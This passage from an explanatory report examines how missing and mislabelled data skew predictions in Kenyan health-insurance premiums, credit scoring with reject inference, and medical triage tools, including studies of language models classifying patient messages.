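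Better questions would raise R-squared. If rural predictions became as good as urban ones, the overstatement in the example would fall from 1.7 times to 1.4, and an R-squared of 0.9 would bring it down to 1.1. Using a more flexible model on the same answers usually helps less. Yamin (2025), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, notes that machine learning often improves targeting only modestly. People may also be tempted to distort their answers to questions that predict income well. In *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (2026), Kenyan stakeholders raised manipulation as one of their concerns.

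Changing the loss, the formula for error that training minimises, would change how errors are distributed across households. Ordinary least squares counts an error equally whether the household is rich or poor. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) discuss alternative losses for wealth maps made from satellite images, which overestimate the wealth of poor places for the same reason. One splits the population into fifths by wealth and adds a penalty based on the fifth with the largest average error. This discourages solutions that gain accuracy elsewhere by allowing a large bias among the poorest.

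Another approach stretches the model's predictions without changing the model. An analyst fits the line Ŷ = kY + m on households kept out of training, then replaces each prediction with (Ŷ − m)/k. In rural Kenya, k would be about 0.46. The correction would remove the average overestimate among the poor, but it would also stretch the random errors, raising the average squared error by a factor of 1/R², or about 2.2. Pettersson and colleagues designed it for comparing the averages of large groups, where random errors cancel out, but a family's premium depends on a single prediction. Stretching also keeps households in the same order, so it would not affect a programme that pays the lowest-ranked households.

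Kenya's designers knew that they had to choose between errors. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government preferred to assess rich households correctly. He reasoned that a rich household that pays too little will never complain, while a poor one that pays too much can appeal. Ordinary regression does not build in this preference. If the designers acted on it, the reconstruction is missing that step, and the real formula may be harder on the poor than the reconstruction is. Khaoya's reasoning also depends on a working appeals process. Florence Atieno, a Nairobi woman who struggled to pay her premium while pregnant, used the automated appeal line and was refused without a reason.

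An agency can also keep its predictions and change how it uses them. The usual rule for cash transfers treats each estimate as exact and gives the most money to the households with the lowest estimates, some of which are low by chance. Yamin tested a rule that accounts for this uncertainty, using simulations based on surveys from nine African countries. With the same predictions and budget, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the usual rule. The gain in reducing the poverty gap was smaller, as the new rule matched the usual rule's average reduction with 6.7% less spending.

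### Which fault in training data does most harm

In the Kenyan reconstruction, the main weakness was that 43 traits reveal too little about consumption. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, studied three other faults by deliberately introducing them into seven public datasets on subjects such as income, credit and skin disease. In each dataset, one group had the positive outcome less often than another. The researchers altered only the data used to build the models and tested those models on untouched data.

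They created underrepresentation by removing some or all of the disadvantaged group, and label bias by changing some of that group's positive labels to negative, as happens when records show a sick person as healthy. They then measured the gap in recall between the two groups. The table gives five of their eight comparisons. Larger numbers mean a worse result for the disadvantaged group. The last column gives the AUC of a model that predicts group membership from the other features (0.5 is chance).

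| Outcome and disadvantaged group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped | AUC for guessing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Disease on chest X-ray, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Low local crime rate, non-white | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, non-white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
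| No reoffending, African American | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Label bias did the most harm. In the income data, changing a fifth of women's positive labels to negative widened the gap as much as removing all women from the data. Removing a group usually made little difference, probably because the features predicted the outcome similarly for both groups.

The third fault was the use of what Ceccon and colleagues call proxies, features that reveal a person's group. Wrong labels did far more damage where proxies were strong. Even if the data have no gender column, a model can use other details to predict who is probably a woman, and learn from the false labels to score women lower. When the researchers removed the strongest proxies, label bias had less effect.

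The researchers also conclude that when a fifth of the labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of training. The evidence for this is weaker, because although leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation in five of those six. They warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They suggest saving scarce, carefully labelled data on disadvantaged groups for testing, because a test set with the same false labels would hide the problem.

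Everyone in the experiments' test data had a complete record, so the models could score people from a group missing from training. The village's 150 poor households without phones have no record to score, so the experiments do not show that coverage gaps are harmless.

### When inclusion does harm

Albert and Delano question inclusion as a goal in itself. Their chapter's keywords include "predatory inclusion", which means giving excluded people access to something on terms that harm them.

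Welfare fraud detection reverses the situation of the poor household without a phone, because being absent from the data protects a person. The agency scores people who claim benefits to decide whom to investigate, and a false alarm can bring an investigation or a stopped payment. Claimants have to hand over details of their income, housing and family to get help, whereas people who have never claimed leave nothing to score. More data could clear some innocent claimants, but it also gives the agency more grounds for suspicion. If investigators concentrate on one group, they will record more fraud there, and a model trained on their findings will send them back to that group.

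Kenya's insurance scheme offers people care but also requires them to pay premiums. Informal workers could stay out of the old scheme, but the new one is compulsory. Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living in Nairobi, avoided registering until she broke her leg. Staying out would not have paid for her operation, but when she joined, she learned that she owed 7,800 shillings, a full year's premiums. She could not afford it, and her friends could raise less than half. The hospital sent her home and operated a week later.

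Muchangi (2025) reports in *SHA to snoop on mobile money, KRA records* that the authority has since gained access to mobile-money, electricity and tax records to catch people who pay less than they could. The same records could identify families whose premiums are too high, but the health ministry planned to raise the average monthly premium from 560 shillings to 880.

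## Credit scoring and outcomes nobody observes

Kenya's health insurer has to deal with every household, even those its formula fits badly, but a commercial lender can refuse applicants. It uses credit scores to pick out people who will repay, and it can do good business even if it turns away everyone it knows little about. The people missing from credit data are therefore not always people the lender is supposed to serve.

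### When a lender owes something to people it can't score

When an ordinary lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid, it loses a sale. Public policy can make that applicant someone the lender is meant to serve. The US Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires regulators to encourage banks to meet the credit needs of their whole communities, and the New York Fed (2025) describes it as a programme designed expressly to improve access to credit. People on low incomes are therefore intended beneficiaries, whether or not they have a credit record. Regulators examine banks under the Act, and a bad result can block a merger. But examiners count the loans a bank makes to lower-income people, or in poorer areas where it takes deposits, so a bank can pass by lending to lower-income customers who already have long credit histories.

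The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from treating applicants differently because of race or certain other traits, and lenders keep race out of their scoring models to comply. An applicant with little credit history is entitled to equal treatment, but not to a loan. The lender owes such applicants a proper decision, so they belong to its target population, even though helping them is not its purpose.

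### Counting Americans without a score

Kambara and Luce report that 7.0 million American adults had no credit record in 2020, and that about 25 million more had a record but no score. About 15 million of those records had nothing recent in them, and about 10 million had too little information. Refused applicants are a different group, though some of them also have little in their records. Many have full records and low scores. The lender knows a lot about these applicants but, having refused them, never finds out whether they would have repaid.

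For ten years, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's published count of adults without a credit record in 2010 was almost twice what it should have been, because the bureau's own data had a coverage gap. The published count was 25.9 million, and the corrected count is 13.5 million. The bureau had estimated the number of records from a sample of one in 48 files at a national credit agency, but the sample lacked some kinds of file, such as those holding only debt collections. When the bureau subtracted the number of records from the number of adults, it counted the people in those missing files as having no record. It also made a smaller mistake in the opposite direction, by counting people as having a record even if their file showed only that a lender had once made an enquiry about them. Correcting that alone would have raised the estimated share of adults without a record by one percentage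 point, but the fuller sample lowered it by six.

The correction mostly moved people from one category to another. The share of adults without a score, for whatever reason, fell only from 19.3% to 18.5%. The category still matters to anyone trying to help them, because a person with no file needs a first account that a lender will report, while someone whose file holds only an unpaid debt already has a history that counts against them.

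The new estimate is the difference between 258 million adults and about 251 million records. If the bureau had counted 1% too many records, it would have missed 2.5 million people, more than a third of its estimate. Duplicates could cause such an error, so the bureau discards any record that disappears within the next four years, suspecting that it was a fragment of someone's main file.

### A thousand applications and 300 missing outcomes

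Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves 700, of whom 70 default, and refuses 300. The default rate among approved borrowers is 10%, but the rate if the lender had approved everyone depends on how many of the 300 refused applicants would have defaulted. If none had, the rate would be 70 in 1,000, or 7%. If all had, it would be 370 in 1,000, or 37%.

The gap of 30 percentage points equals the share of applicants the lender refused. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the general rule that, without further assumptions, the gap equals the share of outcomes that are missing multiplied by the span of possible outcomes. Adding more applicants would not narrow the gap if the lender refused the same share of them.

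*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) reports that in 2012 the online lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and refused 337,277 applications. The default rate on the loans it made was 16%. If it had approved every application, the rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%, depending on how many of the refused loans would have ended in default.

An analyst can narrow the range only by assuming something about the refused applicants. Mansouri limits how far their odds of default can differ from those of approved applicants with the same recorded details. In the example, 70 approved borrowers default and 630 repay, so their odds of default are 1 to 9. For simplicity, the table applies the limit to each group as a whole.

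| Assumption about the 300 refused applicants | Their default rate | Default rate if the lender had approved everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 7–37% |
| At least as risky as approved borrowers | 10–100% | 10–37% |
| Odds within a factor of five of approved borrowers' | 2–36% | 8–18% |
| Odds within a factor of two | 5–18% | 9–12% |
| Same as approved borrowers | 10% | 10% |

The lender's records fit every row equally well, so they can't help the analyst choose between them.

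### What reject inference assumes

Reject inference is the lenders' term for trying to fill in these missing outcomes. The simplest version compares refused applicants with approved borrowers who look like them. Suppose 4% of the 500 approved borrowers with steady jobs defaulted, as did 25% of the 200 without steady jobs. If 100 of the refused applicants had steady jobs and 200 did not, the analyst would expect 4 + 50 = 54 defaults among the refused applicants. The default rate across all 1,000 applicants would then be 12.4%.

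This calculation treats the outcomes as missing at random, meaning that among applicants with the same recorded details, approval was unrelated to whether they would repay. The assumption is reasonable if a computer made every decision using only those details. It fails if a loan officer also considered something that never went into the file. Suppose officers had refused those 200 people without steady jobs because of court judgments for unpaid debts, and half of them would have defaulted. The overall default rate would be 17.4%, but the lender's records would be the same.

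Some methods try to allow for such hidden reasons. One uses a "shadow variable", a trait that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on approval. If the trait is more common among approved borrowers than among otherwise similar applicants, the lender must have been selecting people who would repay, and the size of the difference shows how strongly. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalysed a published study of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and seen 169 defaults. He found no usable shadow variable there or in a second, much larger dataset. He argues that this was bound to happen, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any trait that predicts it.

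In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could check reject inference against real outcomes, using data from Monedo, a firm that made small loans in Spain and employed three of the authors at the time. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications without scoring them, including many it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way.

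Monedo normally accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the 1,967 were typical applicants, between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have fallen behind on their payments, and the rest would have kept up. The refused applicants' odds of falling behind would be four to eight times those of approved borrowers, so an analyst who had assumed a factor of two would have badly underestimated the difference.

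The researchers trained models with different kinds of reject inference and tested them on the 1,967. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | What it assumes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | Approved borrowers are enough to learn from | 0.798 |
| Label them all as bad | Every refusal was correct | 0.668 |
| Bivariate probit, a joint model of approval and repayment | Hidden influences on both follow a bell curve | 0.744 |
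| Give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble them | People with the same details repay alike | 0.804 |
| Parcelling, which assigns outcomes by score band | The analyst knows how much riskier they are in each band | 0.804 |
| Bias-aware self-learning, the researchers' own method | A model can guess the outcomes of a carefully chosen few | 0.817 |

Most of the corrections helped little, and two made the model much worse. In simulations, the researchers' own method did best when it labelled only about 3% to 9% of refused applicants, because guesses about the rest added more noise than information.

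### Why a model can look better than it is

The same missing outcomes are a bigger problem when a lender tests a model. The only borrowers available for the test are those an earlier model rated safe, so the test will not reveal that a new model wrongly favours people the earlier one always refused. In one of Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, a test on approved borrowers predicted that 1.4% of the loans a new model approved would go bad, but the true figure among all applicants was 21%.

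Their remedy is to test the model on refused applicants as well as approved ones. The lender treats each refused applicant's old score as a probability of default and draws an outcome at random with that probability. It calculates the model's performance on both groups together, repeats the draw many times and averages the results. At Monedo, this reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. The method still depends on the old scores being roughly right about refused applicants, and in the simulations it became less accurate when approval depended on a trait missing from the data. The researchers estimate that better testing would add $29 in profit per loan, compared with $3 for better training, if the average loan is $375 and the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes.

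Fairness checks have the same weakness. In the lending data used by *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), people from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applicants but 19.7% of those who got loans. Comparing models on funded applicants alone gave misleading results about how they would treat all applicants.

### How much noise a thin file adds

Scores can also be less reliable for some applicants than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this difference in American mortgage lending, using credit reports on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They had no mortgage outcomes for refused applicants, so they used those applicants' other debts instead. They counted someone as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. More than 90% of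 applicants had at least one other loan. Among people who got mortgages, defaults on other loans were closely correlated with mortgage defaults.

By this measure, the AUC of a widely used credit score was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. The share of variation in default risk that the score explained was 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for the poorest quarter.

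The researchers then tried to close the gap with better models. They trained several kinds of model on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They built separate models for each group, in case debts or missed payments meant something different for minority borrowers, and gave smaller groups more weight in training. Neither step made much difference, and the same facts predicted default in much the same way for every group.

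The contents of the files mattered more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also more likely to have missed payments in the past, which makes later defaults harder to predict. When Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file, differences in the mix of files accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income ones. Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past defaults. Their incomes may be less stable, which would make a first default harder to predict. Adding records of payday loans did not help.

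Noise in credit scores leads lenders to reject some good borrowers, because a lender that can't trust a score falls back on the average for similar applicants. The same pull towards the mean raised premiums for poor Kenyans. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over half of the others. Using a model of the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores for both groups would raise the approval rate for minority applicants by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. The rate for low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also lead lenders to reject some borrowers they now approve by mistake.

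These estimates cover only people who apply for mortgages and already have credit files. The study inferred race from names and addresses, and its estimates for low-income applicants rest on weaker evidence than those for minority applicants. Still, it suggests that thin files stay thin because refused applicants don't get the loans that would have made their next scores more reliable.

### Bank statements in place of credit histories

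If the problem lies in the files, lenders need different information. The most promising source currently is cash-flow data, the record of money entering and leaving a bank account. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) suggests that regular deposits, overdrafts and the age of the account could largely substitute for a credit history. They might reveal "invisible primes", people who are unlikely to default despite low scores and short histories. Automation makes analysing this data affordable for small loans. A $500 loan repaid in three instalments at 36% a year brings in about $30, too little to pay someone to read bank statements. But many of the models that use cash-flow data have not been tested over a full business cycle, so nobody knows how they would perform in a recession.

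Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, tested the idea for FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, with funding from JP Morgan Chase and Capital One. They combined credit files with bank-account data to predict repayment on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019.

| Model | AUC | Approvals at a cautious cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Credit file, standard regression | 0.865 | 65.2% |
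| Credit file and bank data, standard regression | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Credit file, machine learning | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Credit file and bank data, machine learning | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Machine learning helped more than bank data did. This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's result, because a better model can improve predictions for every group without narrowing the gap between them. The small gain from bank data is weak evidence about people without credit histories, since the sample contained few of them and was skewed towards people with good scores and higher incomes. Zhao and Cochran believe the gain would be larger for people with little or no history, but acknowledge that they can't confirm this with their data. Everyone in the test had also opened an account, so some lender had already accepted them.

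Similar tools exist for small firms. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a system that reads the bank statements of Malaysian businesses with too little credit history. All such tools require a bank account, and 5.4% of American households had none in 2019. The tools also supply only information about the applicant, so a lender still has to lend to some people with healthy bank statements and no credit history to learn whether they repay.

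### Lending to find out

The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the lender would otherwise refuse. In the example of 1,000 applications, suppose the lender approves 30 of the 300 it would refuse, and 12 default. Its best estimate is that 40% of the 300 would default, which makes the overall default rate 19%. The margin of error is wide with only 30 loans, but the range for the overall rate shrinks from 7–37% to roughly 14–24%. With 100 loans and the same default rate among them, it would be about 16–22%. This method requires no assumption about the refused applicants.

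Collecting this information costs money. At Monedo's usual default rate, about 530 fewer of the 1,967 borrowers would have defaulted. Using the loan size and losses that Kozodoi and colleagues assume, the extra defaults would cost about $117,000, or $59 for each loan in the sample. Those assumptions are based on American loans, so the total is only a rough indication of the cost.

Borrowers who default are harmed as well. About 1,300 of the 1,967 ended up at least three months behind on a debt, many of them on loans that the firm would have refused under its own model. If a lender's purpose is to help such people, those defaults undermine that purpose as well as reducing its profits. The other 670 or so repaid, and some of them got a loan they would otherwise have been denied. Where lenders share credit records, rivals can compete for these proven borrowers without paying for the test, which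 gives each lender a reason to leave the testing to others. A public inclusion programme could cover lenders' losses, but its managers would still have to decide how many defaults among borrowers they were willing to cause.

Lenders can limit the damage by testing more selectively. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes accepting only some of the applicants a lender would normally refuse, or offering them a smaller loan first. A small loan puts less money at risk, but it is a weaker test, because someone who can repay $200 may not manage $1,000. The lender can also lose good borrowers who wanted the full amount.

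Choosing the most informative cases can save money too. Mansouri hid known loan outcomes and then revealed some of them, starting with those that would most reduce uncertainty about a model's largest errors. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of that uncertainty, compared with 16% for a random selection. The method was designed for outcomes that already exist somewhere, such as in another institution's records. Blattner and Nelson found some of these in refused applicants' other loans, but people who have never borrowed have no loan outcomes to find.

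Banks lend more freely just before a Community Reinvestment Act examination, and Blattner and Nelson used this as a natural experiment to estimate how often the extra borrowers defaulted. About 6.9% of the extra minority borrowers did, compared with 6.3% of the others. These borrowers would have narrowly missed approval at other times, so their default rates are weak evidence about applicants whom banks would refuse in any year.

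Random approval can reach only people who apply, but they may include people who expect to be refused. Federal Reserve figures reported in PYMNTS's *Fed Governor Points Lenders Toward Second-Chance Borrowers* show that Americans who have been in prison or jail are 16 percentage points less likely than other people to be confident of getting credit, but 10 points more likely to have applied for it in the past year.

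## Medical triage and records that measure care instead of need

Medical records describe the care a patient received, and some very ill people receive little care. A model can have a complete file on such a patient and still underestimate how ill they are. This problem is usually harder to notice than the gap in a lender's data, where refused applicants have no repayment outcome, because every patient has diagnoses, prescriptions and bills on record.

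### Spending in place of illness

Nobody records a patient's need for care as a number, so developers often use a proxy label, the amount an insurer paid.

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a patient who lives near a clinic, but $1,500 if the patient lives far away. A nearby patient with three conditions and a distant patient with four each cost $6,000 a year. A model that predicts spending perfectly gives them the same score, although the distant patient has a third more conditions. Kenya's insurer could have reduced its errors by predicting consumption better, but better predictions of spending would not help the distant patient, because the label, spending, understates that patient's need.

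Records understate the needs of patients who live far from a clinic, and a different label might reveal those needs. Changing the label can't help people who never go to a clinic, because they have no records at all.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

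The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical spending in the next, and did not use their race. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

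The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, as measured by laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings. In the simple example above, a gap of this size would arise if the health system spent 79% as much per condition on Black patients as on white patients.

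To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which is unknown when a model makes its prediction, so 46.5% indicates the size of the gap, not what a better model would achieve.

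### Why accurate predictions hid the fault

The algorithm predicted spending, as its developers had trained it to do. Among patients with a median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the predictions against spending would have found almost no racial bias.

Other simple checks would also have missed it. Black patients cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. They cost less, by $1,801, only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same number of conditions. The algorithm also selected Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample, at a higher rate than white patients.

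Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the lower spending on Black patients. The researchers suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes may also contribute. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

The researchers next trained three models on the same kind of data, each with a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

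| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the other models' outcomes reasonably well, so any of the labels could have seemed sensible. But the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

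Doctors corrected little of the bias. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients were more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, the true gap was larger than the measured one. The study could detect need that was under-recorded by comparing bills with diagnoses and test results, but it had no data on people without a doctor or insurance.

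### What the manufacturer did next

The researchers took their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. In total, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the spending label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted spending, leaving the other data and the training method unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

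The 84% figure came from a test on past data, so it does not show how much bias remained in hospitals afterwards. In 2019 the researchers were still working with the manufacturer, without pay, and hoped to include the improvements in a future version. Competitors also had a reason to keep cost as the label, because the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. A developer that switched to illness would probably have looked worse in that comparison.

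Proxy labels remain common in other fields. Galdon Clavell and Magaard list them among the faults they repeatedly found in their audits. One example is the child-welfare model whose developers chose the label that was easiest to predict.

### Robot Laura and one missed death

Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million visits at about 40 hospitals and clinics. Eticas audited it, and the full results appear in the Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura Auditoria algorítmica* (2021).

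The system uses five sets of vital signs taken over 24 hours, plus the patient's age, sex, location in the hospital and length of stay. Its developers trained the general model on about 121,000 hospital stays, using death in hospital as a proxy label for deterioration. If staff respond to an alert and save the patient, the alert counts as a false alarm in the data.

Eticas tested the system on 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil in 2020. Eticas excluded the seven patients under 18 because they were too few to analyse. Among the rest, the system predicted death for 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women, but 17.4% of men and 12.3% of women died.

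Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe this overprediction as deliberate. Each hospital's staff choose the score, from 0 to 1, that triggers an alert, and here the threshold was 0.069. A low threshold produces more false alarms but misses fewer deaths. The system issued 818 alerts and flagged 398 of the 421 patients who died.

The 23 missed deaths were spread as follows.

| Age | Deaths missed among women | Deaths missed among men |
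|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 1 of 12 (8.3%) | 1 of 20 (5.0%) |
| 40–59 | 4 of 52 (7.7%) | 2 of 60 (3.3%) |
| 60 and over | 6 of 122 (4.9%) | 9 of 155 (5.8%) |

Eticas advised hospitals to warn staff that the system underestimates risk for women aged 18 to 39, but the rate of missed deaths for these women depends on a single case. If the system had caught it, their rate would have been zero, the lowest in the table. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 38%. Combining the two younger age groups gives 5 missed deaths out of 64 for women and 3 out of 80 for men. If the true rates were equal, women would still account for at least five of the eight missed deaths about a quarter of the time by chance.

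The audit also found that alerts for patients aged 18 to 39 were correct for 68% of men but only 39% of women. A larger share of the women's alerts were therefore false alarms, as expected when a smaller share of women die (5.5%, against 14.0% of men). The audit is wrong to treat this difference as further evidence that the system underestimates women's risk.

The audit gives good evidence of overprediction but very little evidence about missed deaths among young women. It covered only people who had a hospital bed, and its label could not identify patients who deteriorated and recovered.

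### Too few deaths to learn from

Small numbers affect training as well as testing. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) describes how Yates Coley and colleagues used records of nearly 14 million outpatient mental-health visits to build two models that predict whether a patient will die by suicide within 90 days of a visit. When one model flagged the riskiest 5% of visits, it caught nearly half of the suicides among white patients, but only about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

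The data included 768 suicides, which followed 3,143 visits, or about four visits per death. Black patients made 65 of those visits, and American Indian and Alaska Native patients made 21. At four visits per death, that would be about 16 and five people, respectively. The researchers set aside half of all patients for testing, so the models had even fewer cases to learn from. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, one model had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.83 for white patients.

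The number of deaths can't fully explain the differences in accuracy. Patients with no recorded race made 313 of the visits that preceded a suicide, more than the 187 by Asian patients. Yet the models worked well for Asian patients and poorly for those with no recorded race, for whom the same model's AUC was 0.64. Records with no race entered may be sparse in other fields too.

The Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute suggests that Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients have more trouble getting mental-health care, and that doctors are less likely to diagnose them when they do get it. Both problems would leave fewer warning signs in these patients' records. Officials may also misclassify some suicides as accidents, so the data would label those deaths incorrectly.

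One response is to predict a more common outcome. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) describes a study by Santiago Papini and colleagues, who tested a model that predicts fatal and non-fatal attempts. Attempts followed 6.5 in every 1,000 visits, nearly 30 times the rate of suicides in Coley's data. The model's AUC was 0.85 and varied little by race. But at a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate, it identified 28% of cases among American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 48% among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients.

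Kaiser Permanente in Washington already used a model that predicts suicide attempts in its clinics, and its own audit of that model found no racial disparity. But attempts are a proxy for suicide deaths, and a non-fatal attempt that nobody treats leaves no medical record. Developers therefore have to choose between predicting deaths, which are too rare for a model to learn from, and predicting attempts, which are more common but may miss some of the people at risk.

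A common outcome can still be too rare within a small group to measure how well a model detects it. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, one test included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, so the model's recall for Black patients could only be 0% or 100%.

### Language models that read patients' messages

A language model can assess a patient's own words, so it doesn't need a history of bills or diagnoses. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested this on 3,153 real WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian non-profit about pregnancy and newborn babies. Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters instead of the native script, and more than four in five Hindi messages in the sample were written this way.

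Human annotators marked each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to judge. The table shows the average results of the four best models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| How the models classified messages | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies marked as emergencies | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergencies marked as non-emergencies | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergencies marked as too vague | 11.9% | 19.4% |
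| Non-emergencies marked as non-emergencies | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergencies marked as too vague | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models recognised emergencies about equally well in both scripts. They made the most dangerous mistake, treating an emergency as routine, less often when the message was in Latin letters. The main difference was that they called more of the Latin-letter messages too vague. The harm therefore depends on how the service handles those messages. If a nurse phones the woman, she may lose a few minutes, but if nobody follows up, she may get no help.

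People who type in Latin letters might also have different problems or write less clearly. To rule this out, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 health questions into each language in both scripts. The models still scored worse on Latin letters, by an average of 5.4 points on a combined accuracy score. With the real messages, converting Latin letters to native script before triage removed nearly all of the gap, which means the models had failed to use necessary information that the women had provided.

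The study could not detect symptoms that a woman left out, because the annotators judged only her message and did not know what happened to her. It also could not include women who never wrote.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), used invented patients so the researchers could change one detail at a time. They wrote 60 cases and gave OpenAI's health tool 16 versions of each, varying details such as race, sex and lack of insurance or transport. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, but all 64 came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, it made no such errors in 128 responses.

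The tool underestimated urgency in 17.0% of responses about Black patients and 14.3% about white patients. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a true gap anywhere from 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. An earlier study by Omar and colleagues found clearer effects, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Nine models given identical clinical facts were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment for patients described as Black or homeless.

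Ramaswamy and colleagues also added remarks from family or friends that played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, these remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable. Real patients may play down their own symptoms, but invented cases can't show how often.

Newer models may make fewer errors. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk breathing problems. These cases differed from those used to test earlier models, so the result does not show how much the technology has improved.

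### People who never reach a clinic

The White Mountain Apache Tribe in the American Southwest keeps its own record of suicides, which can show how many people a clinic's model would never reach. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) compared this record with those of the local Indian Health Service unit, which treats most patients in the area but has no specialist mental-health service.

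The researchers examined 36 suicides for which they had at least 90 days of earlier data. Only 18 of these people had made a visit in the 90 days before their death at which staff could have intervened. A model that runs during visits could not have helped the other 18 in that period, however accurate it was.
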